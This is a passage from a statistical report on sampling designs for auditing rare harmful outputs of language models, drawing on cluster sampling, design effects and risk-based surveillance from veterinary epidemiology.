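Correlation matters when the auditor picks a cluster and reads several outputs from it. If the cluster is clean, all of those outputs will be harmless, and reading a tenth adds no information beyond the first nine.

### Two-stage sampling

Veterinary inspectors nearly always choose herds first and then animals within each herd. The epiR guide calls this two-stage sampling and describes it as the only practical method for populations that live in groups. This method requires two design prevalences, one for the share of clusters affected and one for the harm rate within an affected cluster.

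Call the harm rate inside an affected cluster w. If the auditor reads m outputs from such a cluster, all of them are harmless with probability (1 - w)^m. The chance of finding at least one harmful output there is the cluster sensitivity:

cluster sensitivity = 1 - (1 - w)^m.

Now call the share of affected clusters c. A cluster picked at random reveals harm only if it is affected and the auditor's reading also catches the harm, which has probability c × cluster sensitivity. The chance that k clusters all reveal nothing is therefore

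(1 - c × cluster sensitivity)^k.

Setting this to 5% and solving for k gives the number of clusters needed for 95% audit sensitivity. The table shows the results for the example above, with c = 1% and w = 10%, if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Outputs read per cluster | Cluster sensitivity | Clusters needed | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 41% | 731 | 3,655 |
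| 10 | 65% | 459 | 4,590 |
| 30 | 96% | 312 | 9,360 |

Reading more outputs per cluster reduces the number of clusters an auditor needs but increases the total number of outputs, because the auditor sometimes finds several harmful outputs in a cluster when one would have been enough. With ten outputs read per cluster, the clusters where the auditor finds any harm yield 1.53 harmful outputs on average, and the total rises by the same factor, from 2,995 to 4,590. The auditor needs at least 299 clusters, however many outputs they read from each, because the sample has to include at least one affected cluster.

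Swedish authorities used the same figures to plan a survey of sheep, described in *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* (Sörén, Lindblad and colleagues, 2015). They wanted a 95% chance of detecting a sheep-adapted type of salmonella if 1% of herds had it. They assumed that 10% of the adult sheep in an infected herd would be shedding the bacteria, and planned enough samples per herd for a cluster sensitivity of 95%. The survey therefore needed 315 herds.

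### How many outputs to read from each cluster

If reading outputs were the only work involved, the auditor should read one per cluster. Inspectors test more than one animal per herd because, as Stevenson explains, testing only a few on each farm would mean travelling to a large number of farms. In the Swedish survey, sampling an extra sheep took almost no extra work once a farm was taking part. The owner collected droppings from at least 15 animals and posted them to the laboratory, which analysed them as a single sample.

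A new prompt cluster can also require preparation. The auditor may have to learn enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer, find someone who reads the language, or write new instructions for a judge model. Suppose this takes as long as reading ten outputs. In the example, the total effort then equals that of reading 32,945 outputs if the auditor reads one per cluster, 9,180 at ten per cluster and 12,480 at thirty. The total is lowest at about 11 per cluster, or about six if preparation takes only as long as reading two outputs.

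Animal-health surveys usually fix the cluster sensitivity at 95% before considering costs. Handel and colleagues followed this convention, which comes from international guidelines, in their study of foot-and-mouth disease. They note that dropping it could make surveys cheaper, but the best plan would be hard to compute, and testing some farms more thoroughly than others might be harder to justify to farmers. The convention can greatly increase the number of tests. In an example from the epiR guide, 0.5% of herds are infected, 5% of animals in those herds have the disease, and the test detects 90% of infected animals. The plan requires testing 66 animals from each of 622 herds, or 41,052 in all. About 13,300 animals would be enough if inspectors could sample them independently.

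An auditor has little reason to adopt the conventional cluster sensitivity of 95%. In the example with a 10% harm rate in affected clusters, reaching it takes 29 outputs per cluster. That plan requires the least work only if opening a cluster takes as much work as reading about 160 outputs.

### The design effect and the beta-binomial model

The intra-cluster correlation, rho, measures how unevenly harm is spread across clusters. Stevenson defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, which is the variance between clusters plus the variance within them. It is 0 if every cluster has the same harm rate, and 1 if every cluster is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. When harm is rare and most clusters produce none, rho is roughly equal to the harm rate in the affected clusters. In the example, that rate is 10% and rho is 0.099. If a jailbreak template works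 half the time and most other clusters produce no harm, rho is about 0.5.

Clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by the design effect, 1 + (m - 1) × rho, where m is the number of outputs per cluster and rho is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision. In Kaur's illustration, a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

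The design effect is the right correction when estimating a rate. An auditor who wants to estimate a harm rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, needs about 96,000 independent outputs. Reading ten outputs per cluster, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.099, gives a design effect of 1.89 and raises the number to about 182,000. Veterinary surveys make the same adjustment. *Mapping the risk of Rift Valley fever in Uganda* started from a sample of 385 animals and assumed a correlation of 0.3 and 25 animals per herd, which gave a design effect of 8.2 and raised the sample to 3,150.

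The design effect is only an approximation when the goal is to find at least one case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why, using models that attempt the same maths problem many times. The design effect is exact for the variance of the average score, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on the whole distribution of success rates across problems, which the correlation only partly describes.

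The next table shows the size of the error for four patterns of harm, all with an overall harm rate of 0.1%. The auditor reads ten outputs per cluster and wants 95% audit sensitivity.

| Share of clusters affected | Harm rate in affected clusters | rho | Outputs needed | Outputs predicted by the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.009 | 3,120 | 3,238 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.099 | 4,590 | 5,666 |
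| 0.2% | 50% | 0.50 | 14,980 | 16,459 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 | 29,950 | 29,950 |

For a rare harm, the sample size calculated from the design effect is never too small if the correlation is right. In the running example it is 23% too large. That error is far smaller than the differences between the rows. All four rows have the same overall harm rate, but an auditor who reads ten outputs per cluster needs nearly ten times as many outputs when the harm is concentrated in a few thoroughly bad clusters as when it is spread thinly over many.

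All four patterns assume that every affected cluster has the same harm rate, but in practice some templates elicit harmful outputs often and others hardly ever. Infected herds vary in the same way, so *Evaluation using latent class models of the diagnostic performances*, a study of blood tests for Q fever in farm animals, averaged herd sensitivity over the whole range of within-herd infection rates instead of choosing one typical rate.

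The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends over the design effect for tests that find no harm, applies this idea to prompt clusters. It assumes that each cluster has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average harm rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1). The probability that m outputs from a random cluster are all harmless is a product of m fractions:

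b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + m - 1)/(a + b + m - 1).

An average of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.099 give a = 0.0091 and b = 9.08. At ten outputs per cluster, the auditor then needs 427 clusters and 4,270 outputs, slightly fewer than the 4,590 in the table. At thirty per cluster, the auditor needs 6,600 outputs, compared with 9,360 in the table and 11,602 predicted by the design effect. The beta-binomial model includes many clusters with low harm rates, and reading more outputs from each cluster allows the auditor to detect harm in some of them.

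The average harm rate and the correlation therefore do not fully determine the sample size. With ten outputs per cluster, an auditor needs between 3,290 and 4,590 outputs, depending on which distribution of harm across clusters produces this average and correlation. The lowest figure applies if nearly every cluster has a harm rate of 0.09% and about one in 10,000 clusters produces harmful output every time. The highest applies if some clusters produce no harmful outputs and the rest share one harm rate, as the simple two-stage formula assumes. An auditor who knows only the average and the correlation can use that formula to calculate the worst-case sample size.

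Bounding the harm rate is harder, because the auditor usually doesn't know the correlation either. Suppose an auditor reads ten outputs from each of 300 clusters and finds nothing harmful. If affected clusters produce harmful outputs 10% of the time, the 95% upper bound on the overall harm rate is about 1 in 655. If affected clusters could produce harmful outputs every time, the bound is about 1 in 100, which is the rule of three applied to 300 clusters instead of 3,000 outputs. Only the 1 in 100 bound holds for every pattern of harm. An independent sample of 3,000 outputs would have given a bound of 1 in 1,000 without any assumption about clusters.

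### When the high-risk clusters run out

Correlation also limits how much an auditor can learn from a small number of high-risk clusters. Suppose a model's traffic falls into 400 clusters. As in the earlier example, 5% of them (20 clusters) are high-risk and ten times as likely to be affected as the rest, so their adjusted risk is 6.9. If 1% of all clusters are affected, each high-risk cluster has a 6.9% chance of being affected.

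If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the 20 clusters is affected is (1 - 0.069)^20, or 24%. The auditor would then have no harmful outputs to find, so audit sensitivity cannot exceed 76%, however many outputs the auditor reads from them. With a harm rate of 10% in affected clusters, reading ten outputs from each cluster gives a sensitivity of 60%, reading thirty gives 74%, and reading a hundred (2,000 in all) gives 76%.

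The formula for independent outputs does not account for this limit. By that formula, 433 high-risk outputs were enough for 95% sensitivity, but spread evenly over the 20 clusters, about 22 to each, they give only 72%. The formula uses a fixed harm rate of 0.69% in the high-risk group, which is actually an average over several possible rates. With 20 clusters, the rate is zero if none is affected, 0.5% if one is, and 1% if two are.

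The high-risk group may contain no harmful outputs, so the problem remains even when sampling from it is independent. The traffic as a whole is assumed to contain some, because the design prevalence sets its overall harm rate.

To get from 74% to 95%, the auditor also has to read 246 low-risk clusters, at thirty outputs each, for a total of 266 clusters. Sampling without regard to risk would take 312, so targeting high-risk clusters reduces the work by only about 15%. Blickenstorfer and colleagues faced a similar shortage of high-risk farms in Switzerland. Splitting each cluster into ten would not relieve the shortage if all ten shared the same weakness.

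### Measured correlations in language models

These results depend on the correlation, which few studies have measured for language models. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search 120 questions a customer might ask, such as who is the best estate agent in a particular city. Each model answered each question five times, and 25.8% of the responses named an individual professional. For this outcome, the correlation within prompts was 0.258, so with 20 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

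Żatuchin's comparison of languages shows how misleading it can be to ignore this correlation. On nine questions asked both in English and in the local language, models named someone in 37% of the English responses and 16% of the local-language responses. A test that treats the responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. Correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Żatuchin's reported design effects also imply a correlation of about 0.07 for questions about Poland and 0.41 for questions about the Baltic countries, so a single average may suit neither market.

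Bay and Yearick measured whether answers to maths problems were correct, using published records in which two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model had attempted each problem 10,000 times. Across two sets of problems, the correlation between attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. As m grows, the effective sample size from a single cluster approaches but never exceeds 1/rho. For estimating the average score on the whole set, 10,000 attempts at one problem were therefore equivalent to only about two independent observations.

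These high correlations arose because some problems are much harder than others. Bay and Yearick compared separate runs of a smaller Llama model on the same problems and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. Repeated attempts at one problem behaved almost exactly like independent draws at that problem's success rate. If harmful outputs behave the same way, an auditor can resample a single prompt to measure its harm rate precisely, but will learn very little about other prompts.

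Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Over 99.9% of the prompts had only one judgment for a given pair of models. With m = 1 the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation, so allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to the standard errors. The result therefore doesn't show how alike several judgments on one prompt would be.

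Lee also calculates the effect of taking all the judgments from a single cluster. Detecting a small difference between two models takes 1,051 independent judgments. If the correlation is 0.001, a single cluster cannot provide the equivalent of that many, however many judgments it contains, because its effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.001, or 1,000.

These studies measured common outcomes (naming a professional, solving a maths problem and preferring one answer to another), not rare harms.

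### Measured correlations in livestock

Epidemiologists have measured correlations for many animal diseases, and the table includes results from three studies. *Intraherd correlation coefficients and design effects for bovine viral diarrhoea* (Segura-Correa, Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues, 2010) covers 813 cattle from 48 herds in Mexico. *Seroprevalence of Swine Influenza A Virus (swIAV) in Commercial Pig Farms* covers 44 farms in Greece, and *Stage-Specific Associations Between Respiratory Pathogens and Mortality in Sheep* covers seven pathogens.

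| Infection | Animals | Correlation within herds |
|---|---|---|
| Bovine viral diarrhoea | Cattle | 0.31 |
| Leptospirosis | Cattle | 0.22 |
| Infectious bovine rhinotracheitis | Cattle | 0.18 |
| Neosporosis | Cattle | 0.11 |
| Swine influenza (antibodies) | Pigs | 0.21 |
| Seven respiratory pathogens | Sheep | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Survey planners often rely on a rule of thumb that the correlation seldom exceeds 0.2. *Seroprevalence and Risk Factors of Contagious Bovine Pleuropneumonia in Selected Districts* attributes the rule to Otte and Gumm, and *Ecological and subject-level drivers of interepidemic Rift Valley fever virus exposure* makes an exception for highly infectious viral diseases. Several measurements in the table are above 0.2, including one for leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, so 0.2 is not a safe upper limit.

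Uneven cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The Greek study had 2,003 samples, an average of 45.5 per farm, but the number per farm ranged from 3 to 210. If every farm had supplied the same number, the design effect would have been 10.4 and the samples would have been equivalent to about 190 independent ones. Allowing for the uneven numbers raised the design effect to 18.1 and cut the effective sample size to about 110. An auditor who reads 200 outputs from one popular topic and three from another would lose precision in the same way.

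Correlations measured on common outcomes may not apply to rare ones. Macleod, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the Intracluster Correlation Coefficient*, analysed 261 surveys of trachoma, an eye infection, among children in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nigeria. The average correlation was 0.111 where at least 30% of children had signs of active disease, but only 0.015 where fewer than 5% did. They left out surveys with prevalence below 2% because they believed the data would be too sparse for a reliable estimate. Most of the harms OpenAI has measured in ChatGPT are far rarer than 2%.

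There is good reason to doubt that rare harms from language models have low correlations, as the trachoma results suggest they might. A jailbreak template that works half the time produces a correlation of about 0.5 however rarely people use it, as long as other clusters are mostly free of harmful outputs. Until someone measures the correlation for rare harmful outputs, an auditor planning a two-stage sample should try values from perhaps 0.01 to 0.5. With ten outputs per cluster and a harm rate of 0.1%, that range gives samples of roughly 3,000 to 15,000 outputs.

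### Counting prompts or responses

An auditor who samples several outputs per prompt must also state whether a reported rate is a percentage of prompts or of outputs. In the Swedish survey, 17.6% of sheep herds had the salmonella. An earlier survey at slaughterhouses had found it in 0.5% of samples from individual animals. The surveys were 14 years apart, but both figures could easily be right at the same time, because one is a percentage of herds and the other of individual sheep.

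Kaur found a case of this ambiguity in the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The card reports that on 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

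Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts, which shows how strongly harm can cluster within a prompt. Kaur recommends that developers report the unit they counted and either the correlation or the effective sample size. None of the nine public documents Kaur examined gives enough information to work out how correlated the responses are.

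## What happens when the risk of each cluster is only estimated?

An auditor can count the outputs in a prompt cluster but can only estimate how risky they are. The earlier plan to read 433 high-risk outputs, drawn independently from 5% of the traffic, has 95% audit sensitivity at a design prevalence of 0.1% only if those outputs are ten times as likely to be harmful as the rest. If they are only twice as likely, reading them is still better than reading random outputs, but the audit sensitivity is below 95%.

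### When the relative risk is wrong

An output from the high-risk group is more likely to be harmful than a random output whenever the relative risk is above 1, regardless of the group's share of the traffic. An auditor who draws outputs independently and only wants to find one harmful output therefore needs to know which group is riskier, but not how much riskier.

The auditor does need to know the relative risk to interpret a clean result. The table shows what the 433 high-risk outputs achieve at different true values of that risk.

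| True relative risk | Audit sensitivity | 95% upper bound on the overall harm rate after a clean result | High-risk outputs needed for 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 1 in 1,490 | 291 |
| 10 (as planned) | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 433 |
| 5 | 84% | 1 in 600 | 718 |
| 2 | 56% | 1 in 276 | 1,572 |
| 1 | 35% | 1 in 145 | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1 in 74 | 5,841 |

A random sample of 433 outputs has a sensitivity of 35% in every row. Targeted sampling has a higher sensitivity when the relative risk is 2 and a lower one when it is 0.5.

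A relative risk below 1 is quite possible because developers focus much of their safety training on the topics that worry people most, and a model may refuse more reliably there than elsewhere. Something similar happened in the European deer surveillance, where the plan counted road kill as high-risk but inspectors found no cases in it.

Underestimating the relative risk only makes the auditor read more outputs than necessary, but overestimating it produces false confidence, and the auditor can't detect the mistake from a clean result.

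### Why the average relative risk misleads

When an auditor is unsure of the relative risk, planning with a middle value can understate the chance of missing the harm. Suppose the relative risk is equally likely to be 1 or 10. With 433 high-risk outputs, the chance of a miss is 65% in the first case and 5% in the second, so the overall chance is their average, 35%. The adjusted risks are 1 and 6.9, which average 3.9. Putting 3.9 into the formula gives an 18% chance of a miss, about half the true figure.

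The gap arises because the chance of a miss falls steeply as the risk rises from a low level, then flattens out near zero. A risk below the average therefore raises the chance of a miss more than a risk equally far above the average lowers it, because a miss was already unlikely at the average risk.

The error is even larger when the auditor plans a sample size. An auditor who uses the average adjusted risk would calculate that 758 high-risk outputs are enough for 95% sensitivity, but it takes 2,302 to bring the average chance of a miss down to 5%. At that sample size, nearly all the remaining misses come from the case where the relative risk is 1. Each high-risk output is worth three random ones for a 50% chance of finding harm, but only 1.3 for a 95% chance. Uncertainty about the relative risk therefore reduces the benefit of sampling high-risk outputs most when the auditor wants high confidence.

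European regulators use a different rule. Di Piazza, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, gave each relative risk a probability distribution, drew 100,000 sets of values, and calculated the sensitivity for each set. A year's tests passed only if the sensitivity was at least 95% in 95% of the draws. Blickenstorfer and colleagues applied a similar rule to their Swiss experts' guesses. When the relative risk is equally likely to be 1 or 10, this rule requires 2,995 outputs with targeted sampling, the same number as with random sampling.

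The percentile rule isn't always stricter than averaging, though. If the relative risk has a 4% chance of being 1 and a 96% chance of being 10, the percentile rule leaves out the bad case and requires 433 outputs. Averaging the chance of a miss over both cases requires 521. An auditor who has some confidence in the stated odds should probably average, because averaging accounts for how bad the unlikely cases are.

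How much the risk estimates matter depends on how much of the population inspectors test. In 2022 the Czech authorities tested 2,587 of the 4,505 older sheep and goats that did not go to slaughter for food, but only 1 of the 22,196 that did. Di Piazza and colleagues estimated that scrapie was 1.8 times as common in the first group. If the test works as well as it does in the laboratory, that ratio hardly matters, because overall sensitivity would have been about 98% even with equal risk in every group. If the test catches only 70% of infected animals, overall sensitivity was 95.3% with the estimated risks, which was just enough to pass, but would have been about 90% with equal risks.

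### Nominal and real weights

*Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* (Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues, 2014), a US Geological Survey study on detecting chronic wasting disease in wild deer, is the most complete treatment of this problem. An earlier scheme gave each tested animal points according to its risk, then added up the points to measure how much evidence the whole sample provided. Heisey and colleagues warned that such points make freedom from disease look more certain than it is, because they ignore the uncertainty in the risk estimates.

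Their method uses two samples. The learning sample comes from an area where the disease is present and shows how much the risk differs between kinds of animals. The surveillance sample comes from the area under investigation and usually contains no infected animals. A single regression model covers both samples, allowing each area its own baseline prevalence but assuming that the risk factors have the same effect in both areas.

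The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for each quantity and narrows the range as data come in. When a surveillance sample contains no positives, standard regression software estimates prevalence as exactly zero, and its usual formulas for uncertainty fail. The Bayesian model still gives an upper bound on prevalence, which is looser when the learning sample provides little information.

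Heisey and colleagues distinguish an animal's nominal weight from its real weight. The nominal weight is the number of reference animals that would give the same chance of detection if the estimated risks were exactly right. For rare diseases, this is practically the same as the relative risk. The real weight is the number of reference animals the animal can replace after allowing for uncertainty.

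In an invented example, males in the learning sample have twice the prevalence of females, and the model gives them a nominal weight of 2.07. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4 for that weight. If 297 females from the surveillance area all test negative, the 95% upper bound on prevalence in females is 1%. If 297 males test negative instead, the bound falls to 0.58%. It would fall to about 0.49% if the weight of 2.07 were certain. Heisey and colleagues find the real weight by reducing the number of males until the bound is back at 1%, then comparing that number with 297.

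They also calculated both weights for Colorado mule deer. Adult males shot by hunters are the reference group, with a weight of 1.

| Type of deer | Infected / tested | Nominal weight | Real weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect females | 40 / 111 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Suspect males | 40 / 125 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Other deaths | 77 / 1,300 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hunted adult males | 313 / 10,046 | 1 | 1 |
| Hunted adult females | 104 / 5,782 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
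| Hunted yearling females | 9 / 645 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hunted yearling males | 11 / 1,392 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hunted fawns | 1 / 999 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

For most groups, uncertainty makes little difference. Only 22 suspect females are needed to replace 297 hunted adult males. For fawns, however, the nominal weight is five times the real one. About 10,000 fawns could replace the 297 adult males under the nominal weight, but about 50,000 are needed under the real weight. The learning sample included many fawns, but only one was infected.

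To find out what affects the gap between the two weights, Heisey and colleagues compared learning samples that varied in size and in number of infected animals. In each sample, one group had either two or ten times the prevalence of the other. They were somewhat surprised to find that the number of infected animals mattered most, while the total number of animals and the prevalence ratio had little effect. Beyond a certain number of infected animals, finding more brought hardly any improvement.

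They recommend using real weights to plan a survey and track its progress, but running the full model on the sample inspectors actually collected to reach the final verdict. Real weights don't add up exactly, especially where they are far from the nominal weights. The two-value example above shows one way this can happen, since each further clean output counted for less than the one before.

### How many confirmed harms an auditor needs

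For an auditor, the learning sample is the set of labelled outputs used to estimate risk, such as the training data of a classifier that scores each request for risk. If that classifier was trained on a million outputs but only twelve were harmful, those twelve largely determine how well anyone can estimate the relative risk.

This is because, when harm is rare, a standard approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of harmful outputs in the learning sample from the high-risk and low-risk groups. The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula. The table applies the formula to random samples from the running example, in which about a third of harmful outputs come from the high-risk group.

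| Harmful outputs (high-risk + low-risk) | Random outputs read to find them | Estimated relative risk | 95% interval | Sensitivity of the 433-output plan at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3,000 | 9.5 | 0.9 to 105 | 31% |
| 10 + 20 | 30,000 | 9.5 | 4.4 to 20 | 81% |
| 100 + 200 | 300,000 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 12 | 91% |

Targeting saves 2,562 outputs per audit in this example. An auditor who read 30,000 random outputs to estimate the relative risk would have to run about a dozen audits to recover the effort, and the estimate would still be rough. Reading mostly high-risk outputs would not help much, because the auditor must also find harmful outputs in the low-risk group, and finding ten there means reading about 14,500 outputs.

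In practice, then, the learning sample has to come from an easier source, such as user reports, an earlier model, or an AI judge that can label far more outputs than people can. Relative risks estimated from these sources may not hold for the model under audit. Heisey and colleagues advise agencies to collect learning data from their own area where possible. Where they can't, one option is to widen the uncertainty around the borrowed estimates and see how much the conclusion changes.

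Dividing the risk score into more levels makes the shortage worse. Thirty harmful outputs spread over ten risk levels average three per level, and the lowest levels may have one or none, like the fawns. A language model might still use its general knowledge to rank the clusters sensibly, even without confirmed harms, but a ranking does not provide the ratios needed to interpret a clean result.

Harmful outputs can also be numerous but not independent. The Czech evaluation used EU data with 6,806 cases of scrapie, 3,654 in sheep and 3,152 in goats. The formula above predicts a standard error of about 0.024 for the sheep-to-goat ratio. Di Piazza and colleagues fitted a regression model that allowed for differences between countries and years, and their standard error was 0.171, about seven times as large.

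The raw totals even rank sheep and goats in the wrong order. Scrapie was about twice as common in tested goats as in tested sheep, but 87% of the infected goats came from Cyprus. After adjusting for country, year and reason for testing, Di Piazza and colleagues found that sheep had 1.5 times the risk of goats (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). A single jailbreak campaign that produced most of the confirmed harms could mislead an auditor in the same way.

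A year later, *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* revised the estimated ratio to 1.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from equal risk. Twelve of the thirteen years of data were the same, so much of the change probably came from how the analysts selected and grouped the data. They kept the risk factor in the model anyway, partly for consistency with past evaluations and partly because a higher risk in sheep is biologically plausible.

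In *Use of epidemiologic information in targeted surveillance for population inference*, Wells, Ebel and colleagues (2009) tested targeted surveillance in three animal-disease scenarios and concluded that investigators unsure of the relative risk should model that uncertainty and accept a larger sample. For the auditor in the running example, that could mean planning for the low end of the interval. With 30 confirmed harms, the low end is a relative risk of 4.4, which requires about 790 high-risk outputs. That is nearly twice the original 433 but about a quarter of the number a random sample would need.

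### When the plan follows its own estimates

So far the auditor has estimated the risks once and then sampled. Many inspection programmes instead update their estimates every year and move inspectors accordingly. In *Risk-Based Sampling* (2015), Powell, a risk analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, argues that this can do worse than a much simpler rule, and compares the problem to investing.

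Since the 1950s, economists have had a formula for dividing money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk, but it treats small errors in the inputs as real differences. Powell (2017) gave the example of two identical, highly correlated assets that should each receive half the money. If an investor estimates one asset's return at 11% instead of the true 10%, the formula puts 95% of the money into that asset.

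Dividing the money equally avoids this error. Powell cites DeMiguel and colleagues, who compared 14 optimisation methods on seven sets of market data and found that none consistently beat an equal split. They estimated that investors with 25 to 50 assets would need 250 to 500 years of data before optimisation did better.

Powell then simulated food inspection to compare a risk-based rule with inspection in proportion to volume. (The evidence for equal division comes only from finance.) The simulation has 27 producers that differ in volume, average contamination rate (1%, 0.5% or 0.1% of lots) and how much that rate varies from year to year. Inspectors can check about 1% of the 999,000 lots produced each year, and they detect 78.5% of the contaminated lots they check.

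Under the risk-based rule, every producer gets 370 inspections in the first year. After that, each producer's inspections are proportional to its volume times its estimated contamination rate, with at least one a year. The estimated rate is the number of contaminated lots found so far divided by the number of inspections. The simpler rule ignores contamination and is close to sampling lots at random.

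As long as the producers' long-run averages and variability stayed the same, the risk-based rule found more contaminated lots on average. But its inspection rates had not stabilized even after 20 years, when it still tended to inspect one large, risky producer either almost never or very often. For another producer, even after a ten-year trial period of equal inspection, the number of inspections ranged from 29% to 184% of the ideal.

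The rule can make an early mistake almost permanent. If inspectors find no contaminated lots from a producer in the first year, its estimated rate is zero, so it gets only one inspection the following year, which will almost certainly find nothing either. For a risky producer whose contamination rate averages 1% but varies widely from year to year, the chance of finding nothing in the first 370 inspections is about 54%.

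Powell's second scenario added a 5% chance per year that each producer would have an outbreak of contamination. The advantage of the risk-based rule shrank quickly as the outbreaks became more severe. In more than 70% of outbreaks, the risk-based rule found fewer contaminated lots than the simple rule, and it often found none because it had practically stopped inspecting that producer.

Powell describes the simulation as illustrative, and its producers are invented. The risk-based rule is also rather weak. It treats every estimate as exact, including a zero based on 370 inspections, and it wouldn't maximize the number of contaminated lots found even if the true average rates were known. In that case, the simple rule would find about 42 contaminated lots a year, Powell's risk-based rule about 62, and a rule that inspected only the producers with a 1% rate about 78. A Bayesian model like that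 of Heisey and colleagues would not treat an estimate of zero as certain, and might keep more of the advantage over the simple rule.

The simulation supports targeting when risks are stable, and Powell does not claim that simple rules always perform best. The outbreak result is more worrying for auditors, because new jailbreaks and model updates can suddenly change a cluster's risk. More generally, the survey statistics paper *A method to find an efficient and robust sampling strategy* shows that a sampling strategy that is optimal under an assumed population model is not robust when that population model is wrong.

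### Risk scores learned from past detections

Past detections also reflect where people looked. Robert Griffin of the US Department of Agriculture says "The more you look, the more you find" in the introduction to NAPPO's *Proceedings International Symposium for Risk-Based Sampling* (2017), from a meeting of plant-health inspectors.

Suppose two prompt clusters both have a harm rate of 1%, and an auditor reads 900 outputs from one and 100 from the other. On average, the auditor finds nine harmful outputs in the first cluster and one in the second. A risk score based on the number of detections would be nine times as high for the first cluster. If the auditor divides the next 1,000 outputs in proportion to these scores, they will again find nine and one on average, which seems to confirm the scores.

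Dividing detections by the number of outputs read corrects this bias, since the estimated rate is then about 1% for both clusters. But the estimate for the neglected cluster is much less reliable. There is a 37% chance that its 100 outputs include no harmful ones, in which case the auditor may drop the cluster, as Powell's rule dropped producers.

The correction also fails if some harms are easier to spot than others. Griffin notes that inspectors find large, mobile pests more easily than tiny ones that don't move. Similarly, reviewers of a model's outputs will notice a racial slur more often than a slightly wrong drug dose. A classifier trained on the reviewers' findings, however many there are, will give low scores to clusters where the harm is subtle or of a kind they were not told to look for.

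### Clusters with no chance of selection

The worst case is a cluster that has no chance of being sampled. The auditor can weight an output that had a 1% chance of selection to represent a hundred outputs like it, but has nothing to weight from a cluster that was left out. Katki raises this problem in *Issues Surrounding the Role of Representative Sampling* for epidemiological studies, which often leave out some groups of people completely, and doubts that any weighting could make such a study represent the whole United States.

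Auditors can exclude clusters without meaning to. If they read only outputs with a risk score above 0.8, the rest have no chance of selection. The same is true of business customers' outputs if the log omits them, and of outputs in other languages if the reviewers read only English.

The plan to read 433 high-risk outputs also excludes 95% of the traffic. If a new kind of failure appears only in the low-risk clusters, the true relative risk for that failure is zero, and the audit's sensitivity to it is also zero, however many high-risk outputs the auditor reads.

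Without an assumption about the relative risk, even a small gap in coverage makes the upper bound on the harm rate much looser. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random outputs from 95% of the traffic, skips the other 5%, and finds nothing harmful. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.1% for the sampled traffic. For all traffic it is 5.1%, because the sample provides no evidence against the unlikely case that every skipped output is harmful.

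One response is to limit the claim to what was sampled. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, on a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, leaves unsampled areas out of its calculations and applies its results only to the sampled areas. An auditor who sampled only English-language conversations could likewise report a bound for those and make no claim about the rest.

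An auditor can instead read a few outputs from every part of the traffic. If the auditor in the last example also reads 300 random outputs from the skipped 5% and finds nothing harmful, the upper bound for all traffic falls from 5.1% to about 0.1%.

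## How much of the budget should stay random, and how should it change over time?

Reading a few outputs from every part of the traffic leaves less of the budget for the high-risk clusters, so the auditor has to divide it between a random sample and a targeted one.

### A floor that does not depend on the risk scores

The random and targeted parts of the audit are independent samples, so the chance that both miss the harm is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Adding a targeted part therefore never lowers the audit's sensitivity below that of the random part alone, however bad the risk scores are. That minimum was 90% in the Swiss cattle surveys in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*.

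For an audit sensitivity of S with a floor of F, the targeted part needs a sensitivity of

(S - F) / (1 - F).

If the floor is 80%, for example, the targeted part needs only 75% to bring the total to 95%. The table applies this to the running example, in which 5% of outputs are high-risk, the relative risk is 10 and the design prevalence is 0.1%.

| Floor | Random outputs | High-risk outputs | Total | Audit sensitivity if the relative risk is really 1 |
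|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 433 | 433 | 35% |
| 50% | 693 | 333 | 1,026 | 64% |
| 80% | 1,609 | 201 | 1,810 | 84% |
| 90% | 2,302 | 101 | 2,403 | 91% |
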